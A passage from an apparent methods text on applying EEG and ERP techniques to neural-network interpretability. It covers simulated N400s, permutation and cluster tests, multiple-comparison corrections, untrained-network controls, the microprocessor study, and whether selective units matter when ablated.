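In another line of research, the network is a theory of the brain and the ERP is the evidence for or against it. A model of the N400, for example, can read a sentence word by word and store its meaning in the activations of a layer. The change that a new word causes in these activations then stands for the size of the N400:

simulated N400 = |h₁(after) − h₁(before)| + |h₂(after) − h₂(before)| + …

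Suppose a layer has the activations (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) after "The dog chased the". If "cat" changes them to (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the simulated N400 is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.2. If "piano" changes them to (0.2, 0.7, 0.9), the sum is 1.6. The model passes the test if words that cause large changes in the network also produce large N400s in people.

Beguš and colleagues mention similar work by Donhauser and Baillet, who trained a network to predict speech and used it to measure how the brain responds to surprising sounds.

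Such a model can predict the size of the N400 but does not reproduce its waveform, because its activations change once per word rather than rising and falling over several hundred milliseconds. The simulated N400 is the sum of the changes in all the units, so very different patterns of change can give the same value. Researchers can use the model to test an idea about the brain, but they learn little from it about what individual units do.

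## Telling a real group difference from chance

Two groups of inputs almost never have exactly the same average activations, even if the groups were chosen at random. So before interpreting a difference, a researcher has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### What varies by chance

A trained network responds the same way each time it gets the same input, so chance comes from which inputs the researcher collected. The standard error of the difference between two group averages, the denominator of Welch's t, measures this uncertainty. Its formula assumes that the inputs are independent, which is often wrong for speech. Suppose a researcher compares 500 recordings of male speakers with 500 of female speakers, and each speaker made ten. If two recordings by the same person produce activations with a correlation of 0.3, the variance of each average is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7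 times as large as the formula gives. Each average is then about as precise as one from 135 independent recordings.

Training is another source of chance because it usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so training again on the same data produces a different network. In EEG terms, inputs correspond to trials and training runs to participants. FieldTrip's *Cluster-based permutation tests on event-related fields* covers both comparing trials within one person and comparing conditions across several people. Even many trials from one person don't show how people differ.

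The same applies to networks. Krug's face experiment used one published set of VGG16 weights. That is enough to support a warning about VGG16, because developers reuse those weights. But a claim that networks trained on letters generally learn phonemes would need several training runs.

Researchers can compare distances between groups across such runs, but not individual units, because unit 37 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. Suppose five speech networks place "a" further from "t" than from "e" by 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0. The mean difference is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.24, so further runs should on average also place "a" closer to "e" than to "t".

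Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same across random starts. Their example is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero. The individual features can change between training runs, while the set of directions they cover together is reproducible.

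*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recorded brain responses, calculates its uncertainty across training runs. Its conclusions therefore apply to new runs of the same design, but generalizing to other people and texts would require separate scores for each participant and item.

### Small differences in large samples

With enough inputs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the true averages of two groups differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The table shows the result if the samples reproduce this difference exactly. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true averages were equal.

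| Inputs per group | Difference divided by standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 11 | less than 10⁻²⁰ |

The difference is the same in every row. If the activations follow bell curves, guessing an input's group from this unit would be right only 51% of the time. Differences this small rarely reach statistical significance in EEG studies because recording time limits the number of trials, but a network can process 100,000 pictures in an afternoon. Reporting the difference in standard deviations, along with its p-value, shows whether it is large enough to matter.

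### Testing thousands of units

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and none of them truly differs between two groups. If a researcher tests each unit and counts p-values below 0.05 as significant, about 0.05 × 4,096 = 205 units will pass by chance. If the units are independent, the number will usually be between 177 and 232. A map that colours these units could easily be mistaken for evidence of a real difference.

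*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts a famous warning about this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and a standard analysis found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Hartman's *Dead Salmons of Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with simulated noise, and about 5% of the places pass the test.

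The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 units, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000012, so a difference has to be 4.4 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but according to FieldTrip, it also makes the test miss more real differences. With 500 inputs per group, a unit with a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations would pass the ordinary threshold almost every time, but the corrected one only about 64% of the time.

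The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than

0.05 × (its rank / number of tests).

The procedure then accepts this unit and all those before it. If 100 of the 4,096 units pass, their p-values are all below 0.0012. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted units to 5%, so a few of the 100 may be wrong.

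Corrections can also guard against results that depend on one split of the data. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which looks for misleading cues that medical image classifiers rely on, runs six tests of the same kind in each of five overlapping splits of its participants. It counts an effect as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, in all five splits.

### Shuffling the group labels

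A permutation test measures what chance produces instead of deriving it from a formula. The researcher can choose almost any measure of difference, such as the Euclidean distance between two group averages. For two groups of inputs, it works as follows:

1. The program calculates the chosen measure for the real groups.
2. It puts all the inputs together and assigns the group labels again at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
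3. It repeats every step of the analysis that uses the labels, including the averages, the baseline and any mask, and calculates the measure again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. It counts how many of the B shuffles gave a value at least as large as the real one and calculates

p = (1 + number of such shuffles) / (B + 1).

If 11 of 999 shuffles reach the real value, p is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012. The program can reuse the stored activations, so the network does not have to run again.

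Suppose a unit outputs 5, 6 and 7 for three inputs in one group and 1, 2 and 3 for three in the other, so the group means differ by 4. There are 20 ways to divide the six inputs into two labelled groups of three, and two of them give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, which is the lowest this test can give with three inputs per group.

To test every unit in a layer, the program shuffles the data repeatedly and records only the layer's largest difference each time, measured in standard errors. A unit passes if its real difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. This accounts for both the number of units and how much they duplicate each other. If all 4,096 units responded identically, the threshold would be the same as for a single test, whereas a Bonferroni correction would still require 4.4 standard errors. *Permutation statistics*, a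 guide to the EEG analysis package Eelbrain, covers this method and recommends 10,000 shuffles for precise p-values.

The shuffling has to match how the researcher collected the data. If each speaker belongs to only one group, the program should move all of a speaker's recordings together. If every speaker said both "a" and "t", it should swap the labels within each speaker.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests concept directions in language models similarly. It calculates a direction from shuffled labels and steers the model with it exactly as it does with the real one. If both have the same effect, the effect comes from the procedure rather than the concept. A second control steers with random directions that follow the usual pattern of variation in the model's activations, to check whether any typical direction would have the same effect.

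### Why cluster tests need fixed neighbours

EEG effects usually extend over several neighbouring electrodes and moments. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, show that using this knowledge can greatly increase the sensitivity of a permutation test. In a cluster-based test, the program calculates a t-value for every electrode and time point, keeps those beyond a threshold, and joins neighbours with the same sign into clusters. It then adds up the t-values in each cluster, so three neighbouring points with values of 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8 have a total of 8.3. Finally, the program shuffles the labels many times, records the largest total after each shuffle, and compares the totals of the real clusters with these.

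A significant cluster is evidence that the conditions differ, but it does not establish exactly where or when the difference begins, because the cluster's edges depend on the threshold and on noise.

Electrode positions do not depend on the labels, so noise is no more likely to form a large cluster with the real labels than with shuffled ones. The layout of a topographic activation map lacks this property because the program fits it to the group averages. Suppose six units have t-values of 2.1, −2.3, 2.2, −2.0, 2.4 and −2.5 purely by chance. In this order, no neighbours have the same sign, and the largest cluster total is 2.5. A layout that puts similar units together creates clusters of 6.7 and −6.8.

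If the researcher keeps this layout while shuffling the labels, the six units will mostly stop agreeing with their neighbours and the clusters will shrink. The real map will then appear significant although its values are noise. There are several ways to avoid this:

- The program can calculate a new layout after each shuffle. At the speed Krug measured for UMAP followed by the local force, 999 layouts would take about seven hours.
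- It can fit the layout to the units' responses to single inputs without using the group labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change such a layout, so the test remains valid even with the same inputs.
- It can use neighbours that the network itself provides, such as successive moments in a speech network's feature map or the fixed sheet of an All-TNN.

The maximum over single units requires no neighbours at all, and would often be the easier choice.

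### Random groups as a control for maps

In the face experiment, Krug sampled 500 photographs for each category and gives three reasons for calling the patterns significant. The category maps had stronger colours than the maps of the random groups, differed more from each other, and generally scored higher for size-weighted convexity, the measure of how clear a map looks.

Comparing the colours is fair because the category maps and their random counterparts used the same colour scale within each layer. However, judging colours by eye is imprecise. *Tutorial 26*, a guide to statistics for brain recordings, introduces significance tests because visible effects depend on an arbitrary threshold and on the colour map's settings.

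Random groups of 500 are also very similar to each other. With seven groups, a unit's normalized value in a random group is typically 0.04 standard deviations from zero. If the typical value in the real categories is twice as large, the colours look clearly stronger, but the true deviation is only about 0.07 standard deviations. A difference can therefore stand out clearly from the random groups and still be small.

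The 2023 workshop paper does not fill this gap, because all its measurements describe the picture and none measures the distance between groups. To find regions, Krug and colleagues separated the red and blue channels of each map and applied a threshold of 240 on a scale from 0 to 255. Layer 18 scored lower than layer 6, which they attribute partly to its having 512 feature maps, compared with 128 in layer 6. With more feature maps, each covers a smaller part of the picture, so the regions have more irregular edges. A large white area common to all groups also lowered the score, and neither effect reflects how much the groups differ.

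One set of random groups also gives only one example of what chance produces. A permutation test with a single shuffle cannot give a p-value below 1/2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. A proper test could use the stored activations. It would shuffle the 3,500 photographs among the seven categories 999 times and compare the average distance between the real profiles with the average distance after each shuffle.

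### Choosing units and testing them on the same inputs

Selecting units for their large differences and then reporting those differences is circular. Suppose again that none of a layer's 4,096 units distinguishes between two groups, and that the researcher has 100 inputs from each. The 41 units with the largest differences in favour of the first group will have an average difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. With new inputs, their average difference should be close to zero.

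Brain researchers have also used the same data for selection and measurement, which produced falsely high correlations between brain activity and behaviour, according to Méloux and colleagues. The solution is to select units with one part of the data and measure them with another, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did when they tested their language units on new sentences.

Choosing the best layer causes a similar problem. If 12 layers are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score will on average be 1.6 standard errors too high. Neighbouring layers usually have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* bases none of its main results on a layer chosen after seeing how well it matched the brain, and labels its best-layer scores as descriptive.

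### The analyst's choices

A researcher can test too many things without noticing. In an ERP study, someone might choose which electrodes and time window to compare after looking at the waveforms. Four sets of electrodes and five windows give 20 possible tests. If the tests were independent and there was no real effect, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level. Even without such a search, different analysis choices can lead to different conclusions. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which several research groups used the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results.

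Activation profiles and maps involve at least as many choices. A researcher who picks one of 12 layers, one of two ways to group the inputs, one of two baselines, one of the 11 layout methods that Krug and colleagues tried, and whether to apply a mask has 1,056 possible combinations.

No study appears to have measured how much these choices affect topographic activation maps, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did so for circuits. A circuit is a set of connections that supposedly explains how a model does a particular task. Mahale examined how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence, and combined seven kinds of analytic choice in 15,840 ways, using only options from published software. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the task is done and how many parts are involved.

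Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the computation in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late ones. The choice of how to score a circuit had the most influence, but pairs that scored circuits the same way still disagreed 59% of the time. Changing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

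Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the analyses found something about the model. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and unusual combinations of settings count as much as common ones in the figures. Still, the results show that repeating an analysis with the same settings can make a result look much more certain than it is.

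Mahale fixed the plan and the thresholds before running the main analysis. Researchers who draw activation maps could do the same, or report how often a pattern appears across all reasonable combinations of settings.

### Untrained networks

Shuffling labels cannot show whether a network has learned anything, because even an untrained network usually responds differently to different sounds or pictures.

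Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on untrained networks. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then reduced each layer to its main patterns of variation and coloured those that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations passed the 0.05 significance threshold, and a simple classifier also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the coloured patterns. A harder case is an effect that is far above chance but no larger than in an untrained network.

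To detect these, they compare the trained model with 100 randomised copies, using the same formula as in the permutation test. The random networks take the place of the shuffled labels. They trained classifiers or regressions on each layer for three tasks:

| Task | Trained model compared with guessing | Trained model compared with 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (BERT) | better in all layers | no significant difference in any layer |
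| Part of speech (BERT) | better | significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160m) | much better | clearly better in the final layers |

The other layers may still contain the information. Much of what identifies a part of speech is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input, and random layers pass some of it on. The comparison measures what training added in the layers above the input. For film reviews, BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, so it may have learned something about sentiment even though the difference was not significant.

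The choice of random network affects the result. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained input representations and randomised only the layers above them. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. If they had randomised the input representations too, they would have credited the trained layers with information that the trained inputs already contained.

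*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of models trained on genetic data, calls the choice of comparison one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test requires a result to exceed the 95th percentile of every control.

### Recommendations and objections

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers specify what they want to explain and for which inputs, report the uncertainty, compare the result with suitable random controls, and say whether other explanations would fit equally well. They consider the possibility of equally good explanations the deepest problem, because collecting more data doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that make the same predictions. The controls need not take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, and some controls only require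 a new calculation on stored activations.

One control randomly rotates a layer's activations, so each new value mixes many units. The rotation preserves all Euclidean distances between group averages, so it cannot test whether the groups differ. It could test whether single units are unusually specific to a group, because if they are, the mixed values should be less specific than the original ones.

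Some object that the field needs better methods rather than statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies. An earlier debate was about the finding that sparse autoencoders produce seemingly meaningful features even from random transformers. One contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the automatic system that interprets the features. The contributor is also not surprised that sparse autoencoders pick up features of the data rather than of the model.

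Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which produces ideas for later tests. The exemption covers Krug and colleagues' proposed use of their maps as an overview for finding likely biases to investigate, but not the further claim that the patterns are significant.

### Which misleading maps the controls would catch

Both controls compare a number, such as the average distance between group profiles. When comparing with untrained networks, the program should divide this distance by the typical variation within the groups, because training can change the size of all activations. The table shows what each control would detect.

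| Reason for a misleading pattern | Shuffled labels | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| The groups differ only by chance | yes | usually |
| The layout puts similar units together | yes, with a new layout for each shuffle | yes, with a new layout for each network |
| The inputs differ in ways that even random weights preserve | no | yes |
| The network learned to respond to something else that differs between the groups | no | no |

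Krug's random groups address the first two reasons, but only by visual comparison. Running the same 3,500 photographs through 20 untrained copies of VGG16 would address the third and take only 70,000 forward passes.

Checking for the last reason requires different inputs. If photographs of one category are darker on average, a network that has learned to respond to brightness will produce a distinct map for that category, and the map will pass both tests. A researcher could compare photographs of equal brightness, or darken some of the pictures and see whether the activations they produce move towards those of the darker category.

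## What an activation difference says about function

A statistically significant difference in activation shows that a network responds differently to two groups of inputs, but not whether the network uses that difference or what it uses it for. Researchers who borrow EEG methods hope to learn more, because the same methods have helped neuroscientists understand the brain.

### The argument from analogy

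Krug gives this reason for turning to neuroscience in the introduction to the 2024 thesis. The argument has three steps:

1. Brains and deep networks are both complex systems whose workings are hard to see.
2. Neuroscientists have learned about brains from event-related averages and scalp maps.
3. The same methods may therefore help researchers understand networks.

Krug claims only that the methods could help. Even this claim depends on the further assumption that they work on brains because brains are complex, not because of something particular to brains or to EEG.

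Brains and networks are also hard to understand for different reasons. Recording equipment cannot reach most of a brain's activity. In a network, researchers can read every activation, but they lack a short description of how the activations produce the answer. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that if complete recordings of a network do not explain it, better recordings alone will not explain the brain. Averaging over trials mainly solves the recording problem, which networks do not have.

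Much of what researchers have learned about the brain from ERPs came from the experiments around them, such as the long series behind the N400. Anyone who applies the averaging to an artificial network still has to design such a series. Lindsay adds that neuroscientists seldom check whether their tools lead to correct explanations. Studies in which an analysis found nothing often go unpublished, so a tool can look more useful than it is.

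According to Lindsay, a tool suits any system whose data meet the tool's assumptions, even if the system works quite differently from a brain. Two animal species might solve the same task in different ways, and a good analysis would reveal the difference. ERP methods can therefore be useful for a network that does not resemble a brain. But resemblance alone does not make them useful, because a network could be like a brain in many ways and still lack the noise that averaging removes.

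### Which ERP steps still have a purpose

An EEG electrode records a mixture of signals from many sources, but it tracks them millisecond by millisecond. Network activations are exact and unmixed, though they often have no time axis. The layers of a feedforward network run in order, so a researcher can find the first layer that separates two groups, but this gives a position in the sequence of calculations rather than a duration. The table shows how each ERP step changes when the measurement problems disappear.

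| ERP step | Purpose in EEG | Purpose in a feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over trials | reduces noise | summarises responses to different inputs |
| Lining up the recordings | puts responses to the same event at the same time | puts the same feature at the same position, if its position varies |
| Subtracting the pre-stimulus baseline | removes slow drifts | none, although subtracting a mean over groups removes shared activity |
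| Choosing a reference electrode | makes voltages comparable | none |
| Subtracting one condition from another | removes activity common to both | the same |
| Interpolating between electrodes | estimates voltages nobody measured | none |

Alignment, averaging and subtraction remain useful for finding what a group of inputs has in common, but they no longer correct a faulty measurement.

Averaging serves its original purpose, reducing random variation, in networks that use random numbers. An image generator typically turns random noise into a picture over many steps, so the same text can produce different activations each time. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) averages each unit's response over several random starting points, once for a text that names a concept and once for an empty text, which it treats as the "resting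 state" of brain research. The method then selects the units whose two average time courses are not significantly correlated.

This procedure is closer to an ERP than Krug's profiles are, since it has random variation, a time course and a condition without a stimulus. But the selection rule can miss strong responses. Suppose a unit's average activation over three steps is (1, 2, 3) for the empty text and (2, 4, 6) for the concept. The unit responds twice as strongly to the concept, which a difference of means would detect, but the ordinary correlation between the two series is 1, so the method would not select the unit.

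### Krug's own assessment

Krug ends the thesis by asking how closely its methods resemble those of neuroscience, and describes the connection between common artificial neural networks and brains as "more of narrative nature". Neuroscience's success in studying complex systems inspired the methods, rather than a part-by-part similarity between networks and brains.

Krug also notes that aligned averaging is used outside neuroscience. In image processing, pictures are aligned, which is called image registration, and then averaged to reduce noise. Someone who had never heard of ERPs could have developed activation profiles from this technique. In Krug's view, the comparison with ERPs is useful mainly because it leads naturally to topographic maps, which EEG researchers use alongside ERPs.

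Neuroscience influenced the maps more. Krug chose their round outline, even spacing and continuous colours to resemble pictures of brain activity, but accepts that other pictures would represent the data more faithfully.

The resemblance to brain images also misled some viewers. Krug found that neuroscientists and researchers in related fields tended to associate places on the maps with real brain areas, although the two are not functionally related. Someone who knows that the visual cortex is at the back of the head may see a red patch at the bottom of the map as visual activity, even though the layout program could just as well have put those units at the top. People with only a general idea of brain activity found the maps more intuitive than the experts did.

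Krug nevertheless kept the format because many people have seen brain images and can use that experience to understand the maps. This is reasonable for a public talk, where the audience must quickly grasp that colours stand for activity. For research, separate dots in a square frame would show the same values and be less likely to remind anyone of a head.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

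A recording can look meaningful without explaining how a system works. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines an EEG researcher who puts an electrode cap on a computer's circuit board. The researcher finds more activity near the processor whenever the computer has a lot to calculate, and measures the timing of that activity precisely, but still doesn't know how the computer calculates.

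Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar experiment in a simulation. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, because engineers know exactly how it works. The simulation included 3,510 transistors, which are the chip's switches, and ran the start of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers then analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

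One of these methods measures local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many neurons near an electrode. As an equivalent, Jonas and Kording added up the switching of the transistors in a region of the chip, gave those near its centre more weight, and smoothed the result over time. The signals looked much like brain recordings, with different rhythms in different regions and power that fell with frequency in roughly the same way. But the rhythms were by-products of the chip's calculations and were of little use for understanding how information moved through it.

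This result bears most directly on averages over units, such as the one Beguš and colleagues compared with the brainstem response. Krug's profiles keep the units separate and so preserve more detail, but they don't fully solve the problem. Jonas and Kording also examined single transistors and found a few whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that the five they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. The relation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

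They also disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors needed for only one game perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happened to be necessary for that game and not for the others. None of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor", and a different set of games would produce a different list. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because each failure could then be attributed to that operation.

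### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some neuroscientists praised the idea and others accused him of attacking a straw man, as Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported in 2016. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with the criticism of current methods. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute thought that methods for understanding a brain need not work on a chip. He called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits, change as they learn and do not separate software from hardware.

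Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between the chip and a brain call for caution, but they see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain. Many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor, it always responds in the same way, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

An artificial network shares some of the properties in Sejnowski's list with the chip and others with the brain:

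| Property | Chip | Trained network | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input gives the same response | yes | normally | no |
| Works after losing a single part | often not | usually | usually |
| Program separate from the hardware that runs it | yes | the learned weights are the program | no |
| Connections change | no | during training | throughout life |
| Origin | engineers' design | training on examples | evolution and learning |

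The chip study therefore gives reason for caution about networks but doesn't prove that the methods fail on them. Lindsay considers networks a better test than a chip because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs from many others. But the study's main lesson, that a part can respond strongly to something without helping to produce it, applies to any system.

### Selective units and important units

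For artificial networks, researchers can test this separation directly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was and how much the network suffered without it. They defined

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_other is its mean over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for the digit "3" and 2 for the others has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The value is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

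The researchers then set each unit's activation to zero and tested the network again. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, selective feature maps were again no more important than others.

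Layer depth may explain part of the negative correlation. Selectivity increased with depth, while removing units from early layers did more damage, so combining the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and found that it was still negative in early layers but disappeared in later ones.

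These results weaken the suggestion in Krug's thesis that units with a normalized value of zero are candidates for pruning (removing unnecessary units to make a network smaller). A unit with zero in every normalized profile has the same mean for all groups, so its selectivity is also zero. Low selectivity did not make units less important in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, so a developer would have to test each candidate before removing it.

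### Why the evidence conflicts

Other studies found selective units that affect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also removed single units, but measured accuracy for each class separately. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), they found that accuracy on particular classes depends mostly on a small number of units.

A unit can look unimportant when judged by overall accuracy, even if the network needs it to recognise one class. Suppose a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and one unit is essential for recognising a single class. Removing the unit could lower accuracy for that class from 80% to zero, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points. To test what a red patch on a map of "dogs" contributes, a researcher should therefore measure errors on dogs as well as overall errors.

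Redundancy is another reason for conflicting results. Suppose three units each output 1 for pictures of cars, and the next layer recognises a car if their sum is at least 1. Removing any one of them leaves a sum of 2, so the network still recognises the car, while removing all three makes it miss every car. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) mentions an experiment that removed units cumulatively and found that selectivity appeared beneficial, although removing them one at a time had shown no benefit.

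Removing units also cannot show whether a network had to develop selective units to learn its task. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks largely did not need it, and that reducing it sometimes improved their performance. A network may therefore rely on its selective units after training even though it could have learned the task in another way.

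The value that replaces the activation matters too. If a unit outputs 5 for every input, setting it to zero changes the totals in the next layer, but setting it to its mean changes nothing. However, Morcos and colleagues found that using the mean did more damage than using zero in their CIFAR-10 networks.

### Removing sets of units and directions

Recent studies mostly remove whole sets of units and compare the effect with that of removing random sets. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 units that responded specifically to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected how well the model classified musical genres, while switching off random units had no effect. On a second collection of recordings, switching off random units had a smaller effect than switching off the selective ones, and it was scattered over the classes.

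*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) instead identifies units that behave similarly in separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2. Removing these units raised the model's prediction error much more than removing the others, especially in the first layer. How consistently a unit appears across training runs may thus be a better guide to its importance than how selective it is for a class, although no experiment here compares the two directly.

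A few random sets may not be enough for a comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) selects a set of units for each of 16 concepts at several stages of training and compares each set with 320 random sets of the same size. Early in training, removing the selected units did more damage than removing any of the random sets for 2 of the 16 concepts. At the end of training, this was true for 8. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321 (0.00312), just below the strictest threshold for 16 tests, 0.05/16 (0.00313).

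A few random sets did exceptional damage because they happened to include units that much of the model depended on. The spread of the random results therefore keeps growing as the researchers draw more sets, so it is not a stable unit for measuring the effect. The paper instead reports how much more damage the selected units do than the average random set. For the other 8 concepts, at least one random set did as much damage as the selected units or more, though the selected units might still matter more than typical random ones.

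Units can also share a feature so widely that no small set is essential. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) finds units that distinguish function words, such as "the" and "of", from words with more content. Removing a single unit's contribution hardly changed the model's predictions. The researchers then removed the feature's direction from the layer's output, which affects all the units that carry it. If a is the list of activations and d is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new activations are

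a′ = a − (a · d) d.

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1, and a feature raises both equally. The feature's direction is (0.71, 0.71), and removing it leaves activations of 1 and −1. These add up to zero, so the next layer can no longer recover the feature from their sum, but their difference is still 2.

Removing the direction for function words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. This shows that the model uses the feature, but the size of the ratio is hard to interpret because activations in a layer with many units may vary very little along a random direction, so removing it would do little harm. A stricter test would compare the function-word direction with other directions along which the activations vary equally.

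### When the averages match but the groups differ

A profile can also miss a difference that the network uses. Suppose two units have the following activations for four inputs, two from group A and two from group B:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output of the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, second | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a mean of 0.5 in both groups, so their normalized values are zero and a topographic map would show them in white. Their standard deviations are the same in both groups too. But the units always agree in group A and always disagree in group B. The next layer can detect this by calculating

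output = f(unit 1 − unit 2) + f(unit 2 − unit 1),

where f replaces negative values with zero. The output separates the groups perfectly. If someone switches off unit 2, the output equals unit 1, which is 1 for half of each group and therefore useless for telling them apart. Both units are essential, although neither has a normalized value that differs from zero.

An ERP would also miss this difference. An electrode that recorded the sum of the two units would measure 0 and 2 for group A and 1 and 1 for group B, so both groups would average 1.

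A single unit may also carry some information about the group, but much less than two units together. Suppose unit 2 responds only to the brightness of a picture, and unit 1 responds to brightness in the same way but adds 1 for pictures in group B. If brightness makes both activations vary with a standard deviation of 10, guessing the group from unit 1 alone is right only 52% of the time. Subtracting unit 2's activation from unit 1's cancels the brightness and identifies the group every time. Unit 2 has the same mean in both groups, so a developer who relied on its profile might remove it as unnecessary.

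### Units that respond to several features

Morcos and colleagues point to similar findings in neuroscience. Many neurons respond to several things, and researchers can often tell what an animal is seeing or doing from the combined activity of neurons that are each only weakly selective. Such a population has a distributed code, in which the information lies in the pattern across many cells.

A small example shows why this makes a map of single units hard to read. Suppose three units respond to three features of a picture:

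| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog's face | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lettering | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit responds to two unrelated features, so no unit deserves the name "wheel detector". Unit 1 would be red on the maps for cars and dogs, and a reader might conclude that the network sees something common to both. But the next layer can still find out exactly whether a picture contains a wheel:

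wheel = ½ · unit 1 + ½ · unit 2 − ½ · unit 3.

A picture of a dog beside a car, with no lettering, gives activations of 2, 1 and 1. The formula then gives 1 + ½ − ½ = 1, so the wheel is present. For a dog alone, it gives ½ + 0 − ½ = 0.

A different layout would not solve the problem, because the three units are equally different from each other and each feature involves two of them, so no arrangement gives every feature its own region. The difficulty comes from reading the profile one unit at a time. The full profile still contains the pattern, which is why directions in language models can work even when single units have no clear meaning.

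### Testing neuroscience methods on networks

The exchange can also go the other way. Brain researchers can rarely check an explanation by changing exactly the cells it concerns, whereas in a network this takes a few lines of code. Lindsay therefore proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks, and grades the possible outcomes:

1. The analysis finds nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret.
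2. The result is interpretable but too vague to suggest an experiment.
3. The result suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the result.

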